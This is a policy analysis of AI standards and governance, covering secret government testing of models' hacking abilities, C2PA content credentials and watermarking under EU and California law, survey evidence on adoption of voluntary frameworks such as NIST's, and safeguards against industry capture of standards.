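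The amount of secrecy varies a lot between these programmes and the government's new process for testing models' hacking abilities.

| Testing programme | What is public | What is withheld |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests of American models | The five developers' names and the number of tests by May 2026 | Recent results; the agreements also allow classified testing |
| CAISI's tests of Chinese models | Written assessments | Recent findings on censorship, according to Khanna |
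| AITE | Tasks, scores and uncertainty | Test data and submitted models, which are controlled but unclassified |
| Executive Order 14409 | The order and the officials responsible | The benchmarking process, which is classified |

### Is a biased test like Dual EC?

When NIST was hiring staff for its AI institute, commenters on an online forum brought up Dual EC, the random-number generator with a suspected NSA backdoor. One suggested that NIST could similarly rig its AI criteria to overlook something dangerous the NSA was doing, but gave no evidence that this had happened.

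The comparison with Dual EC doesn't work well for a published test, because bias in such a test is usually visible. Nobody could tell from the Dual EC standard whether someone had its secret number. With a published test, a reader can see that the standard allows one attempt per task and calculate how the score would change with 100 attempts.

A bias in an evaluation standard can be hard to remove even when it is visible. Cryptographers knew how to choose constants that would rule out a backdoor in Dual EC, but AI evaluators have no equally neutral way to choose how many attempts a test allows or to define danger. A company that wants a lenient test can argue for it openly and may well be right.

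An unpublished test set resembles Dual EC's secret number. Whoever holds the questions could choose ones that suit a favoured model or pass them to one developer, and outsiders would see only the scores. But the secrecy also protects people who rely on the test, because it stops developers from training models on the answers, while Dual EC's users gained nothing from the secret number. Test operators can also publish retired questions, whereas publishing Dual EC's secret number would have let anyone exploit the algorithm.

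The closest parallel is in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which tells the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Budd reads the order as also letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director, which is the only role the order gives NIST in this process.

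There are good reasons to keep such tests secret, because they could reveal unknown software flaws or what American spies can do. But the NSA also has an interest in the result. Developers of covered models can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and an agency that breaks into foreign systems could use a model that is good at finding flaws.

The process still has two safeguards that Dual EC lacked. Developers can test their own models and, if the government shares its results with them, challenge any that look wrong. The arrangement is also voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures in isolation.

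Secrecy can also hide the lack of a standard. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and CAISI appears to have tested Mythos only days before the model went offline. Transformer reports that the decision resulted from a struggle between officials and business leaders, and that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration for an unclassified account of the process and standards it uses to decide whether a frontier model poses a risk.

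## How content provenance laws depend on industry specifications

The main specification for marking AI-generated content is public and free for anyone to use. It describes Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from. C2PA, the consortium that writes the specification, also decides which signers count as trusted. Laws in Europe and California now rely on this kind of specification without naming C2PA.

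C2PA grew out of two earlier projects, one by Adobe and one by the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Leica released the first consumer camera with the technology in October 2023. Adobe's Creative Cloud programs and several AI image generators attach credentials to the files they produce.

### How a Content Credential works

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials.

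1. The camera writes a record of how it made the picture, including the time and the type of device.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate. A company called a certificate authority issued that certificate, which identifies the product that signed.
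4. When an editor crops the picture, her software adds a second signed record that refers to the first.
5. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

If someone changes the picture without making a new record, the hashes no longer match. If the certificate comes from an authority that isn't on the list, the software can't confirm the signer's identity.

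A valid credential doesn't show that a picture is true, because a camera will correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing a fake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that the protection is narrower than C2PA's supporters have sometimes suggested. The hash leaves out some parts of the file, called the exclusion range, so software can't detect changes there. The paper argues that a credential should protect every bit, including other metadata (the descriptive information stored with a file). *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that forgers can also paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture without using any cryptography.

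### How a watermark works

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. An image generator can make tiny changes to the pixels that people don't notice but a detector can find. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that a language model often has several acceptable next words, and the watermark makes it slightly favour those that a secret key picks out. A detector with the same key counts how many favoured words a passage contains.

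Suppose the key favours half of all words at each step. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 favoured ones by chance, and will use 120 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so a passage with 120 is probably the model's work. Short texts are hard to identify because a person who writes 20 words will reach the same proportion, 12 favoured words, by chance about a quarter of the time.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, on two open-weight models. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39% of marked passages 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and 56% to 59% of those 400 tokens long. It did little better than guessing on computer code, because code leaves a model few choices. The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of ordinary prose. On code, one model gave correct answers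 about three percentage points less often, and the other showed no loss.

### How marks get lost

A credential is separate from the picture it describes, so a screenshot copies the picture but not the credential. Saving a file in another format can also remove the credential, and many social networks strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

Watermarks survive these changes more often. They can still disappear when someone rewords a text or, according to *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026), edits a picture with an AI image tool.

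C2PA lets a watermark point to a stored copy of a picture's credential, so software can find the record again after a screenshot. This works only if someone keeps the copy and the viewer's software can read the watermark. If both the watermark and the credential are gone, the viewer can't tell whether the picture came from an ordinary camera, a generator that adds no marks, or a generator whose marks were lost.

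### Article 50 and the EU code

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

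The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains those four adjectives, in place of the kind of harmonised standard the Act uses for high-risk systems. Six independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting, and more than 187 participants contributed. The Commission published the code on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the duty began.

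The code generally requires images, audio and video to carry two marks, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. Companies that sign the code must also provide a free detector, though they may limit access to the one for plain text. The marks are supposed to survive compression, cropping and screenshots, as far as technically feasible.

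The code doesn't set a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company tests its marks against its own benchmarks. The code also requires watermarks on texts of just over 200 tokens. At about that length, Nemecek and colleagues' detector missed 61% of marked passages, though a better detector might catch more. The code states that watermarks on such short texts may be less reliable.

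A requirement to use "relevant established standards" for metadata brings in C2PA. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets metadata standards for news media, concludes that only C2PA's technology meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. IPTC has a stake in this because C2PA records use its vocabulary for AI-generated content. But its conclusion is plausible because, according to the code, no interoperability standards exist yet "except for digitally signed metadata".

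C2PA's specification has thus gained practical force in Europe without the checks that EN 18286 went through. The Commission didn't request it, national standards bodies didn't vote on it under the AI Act, and the Commission hasn't cited it in the Official Journal. Its legal effect is therefore weaker. Paul Friedl predicted in *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that following the code would create a presumption of compliance if the Commission approved it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July, but under its text, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

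Companies still have good reason to sign the code, because the European Commission says its enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to it. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission's list of AI providers that had signed contained 95 names when last updated, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Midjourney, xAI and Stability AI, which all offer image generators, were not on the list, but Article 50 covers them anyway.

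### California and Congress

California's law came first, and the experts who led the code's work on marking said it had helped them define and negotiate their rules, according to the California State Senate (2026). The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942 and amended it with AB 853, which delayed its start to 2 August 2026. It covers publicly accessible services that generate images, video or audio and have more than one million monthly users. These services must embed a hidden mark, offer users a visible one and provide a public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

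From January 2027, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* requires large online platforms to check uploads for provenance data, but only data "compliant with widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". C2PA is the obvious candidate, and IPTC, whose simpler tag Meta uses, probably qualifies too.

Under this wording, a platform's legal duty depends on which specifications companies adopt. A platform doesn't have to look for a mark that few companies use, so if the largest companies were slow to adopt a better specification, the platforms' duty to detect it would also be delayed. C2PA can also change what platforms have to read by revising its specification, once enough companies adopt the new version. NIST has similar power over the Colorado and Texas defences, but it is a public agency.

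California's law has an important advantage over the EU code because it places a duty on the platforms where most people see the content. The code only encourages signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve metadata. California will add duties for model-hosting sites and for makers of cameras and recorders in 2027 and 2028.

Congress has considered giving NIST a larger role. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill directing NIST to support research and standards for determining the origin of digital content, Roll Call reported. The COPIED Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2024, would also have NIST develop provenance standards. Either bill could give legislatures a public alternative to C2PA's specification, but political redirection of NIST would then affect provenance standards too.

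### Who decides which signers count

C2PA's charter gives its members unequal power (C2PA, 2025). Only "steering members" have seats on the steering committee. "General members" can join any working group, while "contributor members" can join only those the steering committee designates and have no part in decisions that need a supermajority. Several companies with duties under the new laws, including Meta, sit on the steering committee.

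C2PA's control of the trust list may be more important than its control of the specification's text. The consortium introduced an official list with version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024, but according to a C2PA (2025) white paper, the list was "internally maintained & unofficial" until recently. The list is now part of a formal conformance programme. A company submits its product for a technical and security evaluation and signs a legal agreement. If the product passes, C2PA issues a letter that the company needs to get a certificate from an authority that C2PA has approved.

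The same organisation therefore writes the specification, judges the products and chooses who can issue certificates. *Raising the bar for trust*, from the Adobe-founded Content Authenticity Initiative, compares the programme to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification. The comparison is fair as far as compatibility goes, but an uncertified camera app can make a genuine picture look suspicious, which is a different problem from a headset that may not connect.

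C2PA has replaced its interim list of signers, and it stopped adding to the old list on 1 January 2026. Pictures signed under that list remain valid by the old rules, but checking software doesn't have to accept those rules. Because of C2PA's decision, one program may show an older photograph as trusted while another doesn't.

### Small toolmakers, open models and anonymous speakers

C2PA charges no licence fee, and developers don't have to join to use the specification. A small toolmaker still has to pass the evaluation and buy a certificate, whose price the certificate authority sets. One authority, SSL.com, warns in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that applying "can be complex" and sells a premium service with templates and specialist help. That is a sales page, but it suggests a large company's legal and security staff would be an advantage.

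News publishers have another option, a trust list that IPTC keeps for them. But software that consults only C2PA's list will treat a publisher on IPTC's list as an unknown signer. Paquin's *Trust List Information* proposes that credentials could include a link to the signer's trust list, so that software could show readers more.

Open-source models pose a harder problem. Article 50 applies to systems built on them, but anyone who downloads such a model can delete the code that adds the watermark. If the developer includes a signing key, anyone can copy it and use it to sign other files. The EU code therefore relaxes its rules on key secrecy for systems that run on a user's own computer. The code's only request of open-source developers is to tell users in the documentation that they shouldn't remove the marks. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) had asked for stronger requirements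 on open-weight models in its comments on an earlier draft.

California's licensing rule suits open-source models even less well. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the marks. Open-source licences normally let anyone modify the software, and the developer may not know who is using it.

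A credential can endanger journalists' sources and anonymous speakers by revealing too much. WITNESS complained that the draft code covered privacy in its sections on watermarks and logging but not in the one on signed metadata. Under the final version, companies are to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. Even so, an exact time and a camera model could help the police work out who filmed a protest. If a witness removes the credential to stay safe, the file looks like a forgery whose marks have been stripped out.

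C2PA replies that its core specification deliberately has no way to name a person or organisation. Some groups are developing extensions that do, for cases where everyone understands the risks. Cameras can sign pictures without an internet connection, and credentials don't restrict what people do with a file. These are good answers on cost and privacy, but they don't address the consortium's control of the trust list.

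C2PA is less convincing on security. A forger could steal a signing key or point a certified camera at a screen, but C2PA calls faking a credential "infeasible" on the grounds that it would require breaking modern cryptography.

### How often the marks reach viewers

A viewer learns that an image is AI-generated only if the generator marks it, the mark is still intact when the image reaches the platform, and the platform displays a label. If each stage worked 80% of the time and failures were independent, about half of all AI images would reach viewers with a label.

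Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, checked whether 50 widely used systems mark the images they generate. They made at least two images with each system, usually one of a PhD student and one fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files, the documentation and any available code for marks.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested the later stages. In October 2025, it posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and it repeated the test in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. After the new laws took effect in August, it worked with WITNESS to test companies' detection tools and published the results in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*.

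| Test | Stage | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | Creation | 50 image generators | 19 had a machine-readable mark, 5 of them only on some images; 4 always added a visible label |
| Indicator, October 2025 | Creation to display | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled; Pinterest did best, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Creation to display | More than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 |
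| Indicator and WITNESS, August 2026 | Detection | 13 AI companies | 7 appeared to have no public detector; only 1 of the rest caught all of its own company's images |

Large developers were far more likely to add marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues found them in 8 of the 10 systems whose providers had trained their own model, but in only 11 of the other 40. Many apps built on Stability AI's or Black Forest Labs' models showed no trace of the watermark those developers use. The study predates the legal duty, and it may have missed some marks because public detectors existed for only a few watermarks.

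Indicator's tests alone can't show whether a platform removed a mark or ignored it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) helps explain the March results, in which LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but missed different content. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not IPTC's simpler tag, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and missed Meta's images. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't interpret the newer style of C2PA record that Google used, so it labelled content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google.

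A company can endorse a specification but do little to adopt it. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that Meta's generator didn't seem to add Content Credentials and that Instagram didn't read them. After the first audit, Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, had acknowledged that many platforms read the data without showing it to users, and he expected this to improve within months. By March every platform except Instagram had improved.

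The new laws have probably increased the number of marks and detectors. After 2 August, Anthropic said that every new Claude model would watermark all its text, and EBU Spotlight (2026) reports that Meta and TikTok launched detectors over the summer. Indicator said the seven companies without a detector appeared to be breaking the law. The apparent violation is clearer in California, where the duty applied immediately, than in the EU, where existing systems had until December to comply.

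Outsiders may also be unable to check a company's detector. Nemecek and colleagues could test only the public version of SynthID-Text, because no public tool can test the watermarks in Claude or Google's Gemini. A student wrongly accused of using Claude would have to challenge the result through Anthropic's own detector. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish their detectors' error rates and submit to independent audits, neither of which Article 50 requires.

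All these tests used ordinary content whose origin nobody had tried to hide. Friedl argues that the EU code pays too little attention to people who do try. They can choose a generator that adds no marks, or use a free public detector to check whether they have removed one. He would limit access to some detectors and have AI companies help develop forensic tools, which look for signs of AI generation without needing a mark. The code makes forensic tools optional because they aren't yet reliable enough.

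## Whether voluntary frameworks are adopted and change conduct

Companies can endorse an AI safety framework without using it, much as Meta did with C2PA's specification, or use it without letting anyone check. Surveys often fail to distinguish between endorsement, use and verification. An organisation endorses a framework by praising it or signing up to it, and uses it by working differently because of it. Verification means an outsider has compared the organisation's practice with the text.

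Suppose 1,000 companies answer a survey about a voluntary framework, and each group in this invented example is part of the group above it.

| What the company has done | Companies | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the framework good practice | 700 | 70% |
| Uses at least some of it | 350 | 35% |
| Uses every part that applies to it | 140 | 14% |
| Has had an outside check | 35 | 3.5% |
| Passed the check | 28 | 2.8% |

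A supporter could correctly report 70% approval, and a critic could correctly report 2.8% verified compliance. The critic's figure probably understates good practice, because some of the 105 companies that use the whole framework without an outside check will be using it well, though nobody can tell which ones. In a real survey, many companies also don't answer, and those with weak practices have the least reason to.

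### Early surveys of the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, released in February 2014, has the longest record. It is voluntary and lists desirable outcomes under a few broad functions, as the later AI RMF does. Its functions include "protect" and "detect". NIST wrote it for critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies, but anyone can use it.

Two years later, NIST's *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success* announced that 30% of US organisations used the framework and that the figure would reach 50% by 2020. Both numbers came from the research company Gartner. The announcement gave no sample size and didn't explain what counted as use.

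A survey published the following month found almost the same share, 29%. The market research firm Dimensional Research questioned 338 American IT and security professionals about their own employers. The security company Tenable paid for the survey and used the press release about it to promote its software for applying the framework.

Tenable reported the survey's most favourable figure, 70%, in two ways. *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption Linked to Higher Security Confidence* (2016) reports that 70% of respondents praised the framework as an industry best practice. *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption on the Rise* applies the figure only to respondents who had adopted the framework or planned to. SC Magazine reported that 14% planned to adopt it within a year, which brings the total to 43% when existing users are included. Seventy per cent of that group is about 30% of all respondents.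 Other respondents may also have liked the framework, but this figure doesn't include them.

Of the 29% of respondents who used the framework, 64% applied only some of the recommended controls, so at most about one respondent in ten applied all of them. NIST intended organisations to choose the controls that suited their risks, so partial use isn't necessarily a failure. Cost probably also affected the choice, since more than half of current and future adopters said that full conformity needed a high level of investment. Users also cited the lack of any regulatory requirement. Large organisations were about twice as likely as small ones to use the framework (37% against 17%).

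A later survey of 324 people for Tenable's *Trends in Cybersecurity Frameworks and Foundational Controls* found that adoption of security frameworks in general had "stalled". Only NIST's framework gained users.

### What federal agencies could measure

Congress asked its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review the framework. GAO repeatedly told the nine federal agencies that share responsibility for 16 sectors of critical infrastructure to find out how many organisations in their sectors used it. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that by late 2021, more than seven years after the framework was published, the agencies had done so for three sectors, taken first steps in four, and done nothing to measure adoption in the other nine.

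Some agencies have since reported more, and GAO tracks their progress on the web page for its earlier report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). Even the better figures often measure something other than use.

| Sector | What the agencies found | Why it is weak evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | About 95% of relevant contracts had a clause requiring a related NIST standard | A clause doesn't show that the contractor obeyed it |
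| Water utilities | 146 of 264 eligible utilities had adopted the framework | The assessments were voluntary |
| Energy | 71% of those who answered a poll said they used it, most of them alongside another model | The poll went to 145 experts at only 77 companies |
| Information technology | 63 of 100 small and medium-sized businesses used it | The sector has thousands of businesses |
| Hospitals | Those that responded had adopted 70.7% of the framework | This is a share of the framework, not of hospitals |
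| Food and agriculture | Too few replies to be useful | Companies were unwilling to share information |

Officials at the Treasury, which oversees the financial sector, said they had no authority to make banks answer questions about the framework. In 2023 the department planned to develop measures with the industry, but it hadn't finished by February 2025. The Agriculture Department concluded in January 2025 that the framework's benefits to its sector were "unknown". GAO still marked its recommendation to that department as implemented, because officials had tried to determine the benefits.

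The water utilities provide some evidence of changed practice. The 146 utilities reported carrying out 38% of the framework's activities at their first assessment and 50% after two follow-ups. But they had volunteered for the programme, reported their own progress, and received government help. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the framework.

### When the government makes a framework compulsory

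In May 2017, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13800* made the framework compulsory for federal agencies. Agency heads had to use it "effective immediately" and report within 90 days on their plans for implementing it.

A year later, officials rated 71 of the 96 agencies they assessed as "at risk" or "high risk", partly because the agencies had not adopted elements of the framework. The rating also covered other weaknesses, so the 71 agencies had not necessarily ignored the order, but the result suggests that a legal duty can take a long time to change large organisations. Because the order required agencies to report, officials had the information on adoption that the Treasury couldn't get from banks.

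The Defense Department used its contracts to require companies to follow the related NIST standard, but in 2019 its inspector general found that the department did not consistently track whether they did. The department has since developed a certification programme that verifies a company's safeguards as a condition of winning a contract, a check that most voluntary frameworks lack.

### Ohio's legal reward

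Ohio instead offered businesses protection in court. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces this approach to a 2012 data breach at Nationwide. Investigations lasted five years, and negotiators kept returning to what "reasonable security" meant in the settlement talks. A task force set up by Mike DeWine, then the state's attorney general, decided that trying to scare businesses had not worked and that they needed an economic reason to improve.

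The resulting 2018 law, now the Ohio Revised Code chapter *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives a company a defence if it follows a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The first framework listed is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Whether a programme is adequate depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools.

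The defence applies only to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach, and the attorney general can still take enforcement action, so Curtiss overstates the reward by describing it as effective immunity from civil lawsuits. A company may also struggle to prove that it qualifies. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* notes that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A company might therefore learn whether its programme was good enough only after a breach, when it has to persuade a court.

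Curtiss counts six states with such laws before 2025, and Texas then added protection for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. The protection varies by state. Connecticut's law protects companies only from punitive damages, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and doesn't apply if a company's failure was grossly negligent. Utah denies its defence to a company if the breach was caused by a threat it knew about and didn't act on in reasonable time.

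The spread of these laws shows that legislators like the idea. To find out whether the laws improve security, researchers would have to compare how security changed after a state's law took effect with how it changed in similar states without one.

### The AI frameworks

The AI RMF has the same measurement problem as the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so surveys have to rely on what companies say about themselves. A company may claim to "align with" the framework whether it has held a meeting about it or rebuilt its testing programme. State laws that cite the AI RMF give companies a reason to claim alignment, but they don't produce a reliable count of users. H.R. 9363 would have CAISI's director assess the adoption of voluntary AI standards, but the Treasury's experience suggests that many companies won't answer unless they have to.

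ISO/IEC 42001 allows better evidence because an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. But a certificate covers a management system whose boundaries the organisation defines, not the safety of a particular model. The number of certificates is a poor measure of how much AI development they cover, because each could apply to all of a company's AI work or to one small department.

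### Who signed the European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to identify and reduce serious risks.

Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way. A company that signs can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while one that refuses must show compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the European Commission of forcing US companies to sign.

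Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. An early version of the European Commission's list had 28 names, and a later version had 21. Eight names had been removed, including Accexible and Lawise, and one had been added. The lists don't include reasons for the changes. The drop in the count overstates their importance, because a count gives an obscure start-up the same weight as Google. The big developers on the early list stayed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

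Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". No Chinese company was on the initial list of signatories.

A developer that refuses to sign the code can still have its own safety framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared developers' own frameworks with the code's measures. Meta's was dated 14 July 2025, four days before the company announced that it wouldn't sign. Unlike the code, this framework can be rewritten by Meta whenever it likes.

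For the first year, nobody could enforce the duties that the code explains. The Commission's AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests could eventually show whether signatories do what they promised.

Some of the promises are still hard to interpret. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking serious risks. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* offered a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for this measure because it needed more clarification than the related ones. Two companies that signed the code more than a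 year earlier could have assigned these responsibilities quite differently.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", where "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports.

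*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He planned to appoint one person and a committee of about ten to oversee it. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

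Meta signed this accord after rejecting the European code, probably because the accord requires less and has no regulator to enforce it, although pressure from the president may also have mattered. As with audits of a developer's own safety framework, a good report wouldn't show that the controls were strict enough. The reports go to the company's own board, so outsiders may not learn of a bad one.

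The promise of an outside audit makes the accord stronger than a bare statement of principles. Hashim and colleagues reported that frontier developers have until 31 December to hire their auditors, so it is too early to tell whether the promise will change their conduct.

### Does joining change behaviour?

Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members can misstate the programme's effect, because companies choose whether to join. Suppose an industry has 100 careful companies that each break two rules a year and 100 careless ones that each break ten. A new programme changes no company's conduct, but 80 of the careful companies join and only 20 of the careless ones. Members then average 3.6 violations a year and non-members 8.4, so the programme looks effective because it attracted companies that were already careful.

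The bias can also make a useful programme look harmful, if careless companies join to improve their reputations. Researchers call both problems selection effects, and can reduce them by following the same companies over time, or by modelling what leads a company to join and adjusting the comparison for it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry's trade association. The association adopted it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for accidents. King and Lenox used public data to compare each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

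This result is worse for the programme than finding no difference, but it doesn't prove that Responsible Care made companies pollute more. Members might have improved even more slowly without it. King and Lenox argue that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its standards, because it had no explicit sanctions for members that failed to comply. The association later required members to obtain outside certification.

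Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reached a more favourable conclusion about ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they examined about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. To account for selection bias, they modelled the decision to join together with its effect. This method relies on assumptions about why facilities join, so it reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

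Outside audits may explain why the two programmes performed differently. ISO 14001 certification requires an independent auditor's approval, whereas Responsible Care members largely assessed themselves during the period King and Lenox studied. Managers who expect an audit have a reason to finish the paperwork, and may find real problems while doing so.

Two studies can't settle this, though. King and Lenox measured emissions, while Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the law, and a plant can comply and still pollute heavily. Potoski and Prakash emphasised reputation, arguing that certification is worth the cost because it impresses customers and regulators. An audit probably helps by making that reputation believable, so the two explanations are compatible.

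ISO 14001 auditors also check a company's management system rather than how much it pollutes. If ISO/IEC 42001 works the same way, it might make AI companies better at keeping records and following the law without making their models much safer. Researchers could compare chemical companies' promises with public data on emissions from each plant, but many of the most relevant test results for AI are private.

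### Why rewards make capture more tempting

Few companies fully adopt a demanding framework out of conviction alone. A legal defence, a purchasing rule or the prospect of smaller fines gives them a reason to adopt it, which is good if the framework is sound, but also a reason to influence its text.

Suppose one testing requirement costs each company $200,000 a year and 1,000 companies could follow the standard. If only 50 do, removing the requirement saves the industry $10 million a year. If a safe harbour persuades 800 to follow it, removing the requirement saves $160 million. Sending an engineer to the committee to argue for removal costs the same in both cases, so wider adoption gives companies more reason to do it. A weak standard also does the public more harm when more people rely on it.

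Intelligence agencies have similar incentives. Certification made Dual_EC_DRBG much more useful to an eavesdropper because it gave companies a reason to put it in their products.

Organisations that write standards also gain when a law sends them users. In *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State*, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) welcomed the Texas law because it recognised the security controls that CIS publishes. An organisation that wants more laws to cite its work has some reason to avoid requirements that businesses would find too expensive, though CIS's support for the law is not evidence of capture, and its controls may well deserve the recognition.

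Ohio's list of alternatives makes any one framework less valuable to capture, because companies can choose another. It also lets them pick whichever is cheapest to follow, so an industry that wanted weaker duties would need to weaken only one of the listed frameworks. Texas's AI law, which accepts NIST's framework and other recognised ones, has the same strength and weakness.

When a standard matters more, critics as well as companies may help write it. Trade unions and consumer groups have joined JTC 21 because its standards will have legal effects, and they would have less reason to spend scarce time on a document nobody had to follow. Large companies can still add staff more easily than these groups when a standard becomes important.

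Companies that helped draft NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had less to gain from a weak text because NIST wrote it four years before Ohio attached a legal reward to it. By the time NIST published a revised version in 2024, Ohio, Utah, Connecticut and Iowa offered some legal protection for following the framework. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt to each revision, so every future revision will affect their legal defences, though this doesn't suggest that anyone weakened the 2024 version. JTC 21's members have worked under pressure from legal consequences from the start, because they know that their first editions are meant to carry a presumption of conformity.

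## Which safeguards reduce capture and hidden influence

A law that rewards companies for following a standard also gives them more reason to weaken it, so the standard needs protection. Most safeguards address only one or two of the four failures (industry dominance, concealed influence, political redirection and non-adoption), and some make another more likely.

### Limits in the statute

Legislators can set the important numbers themselves, which is how the EU's product safety system is supposed to work. As Galvagna explains, lawmakers decide how much exposure to a hazard is permissible, and standards bodies work out how products can stay within the limit. A standards committee can't relax a limit that is in the statute, and a new administration can't drop it without a vote.

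The AI Act contains one such number, a limit of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) used in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this limit belongs in the most strictly regulated class. Regulators can check this from a developer's records. But a more efficient developer could build an equally dangerous model while staying below the limit. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the limit without new legislation, which gives officials back some of the discretion that the limit removed.

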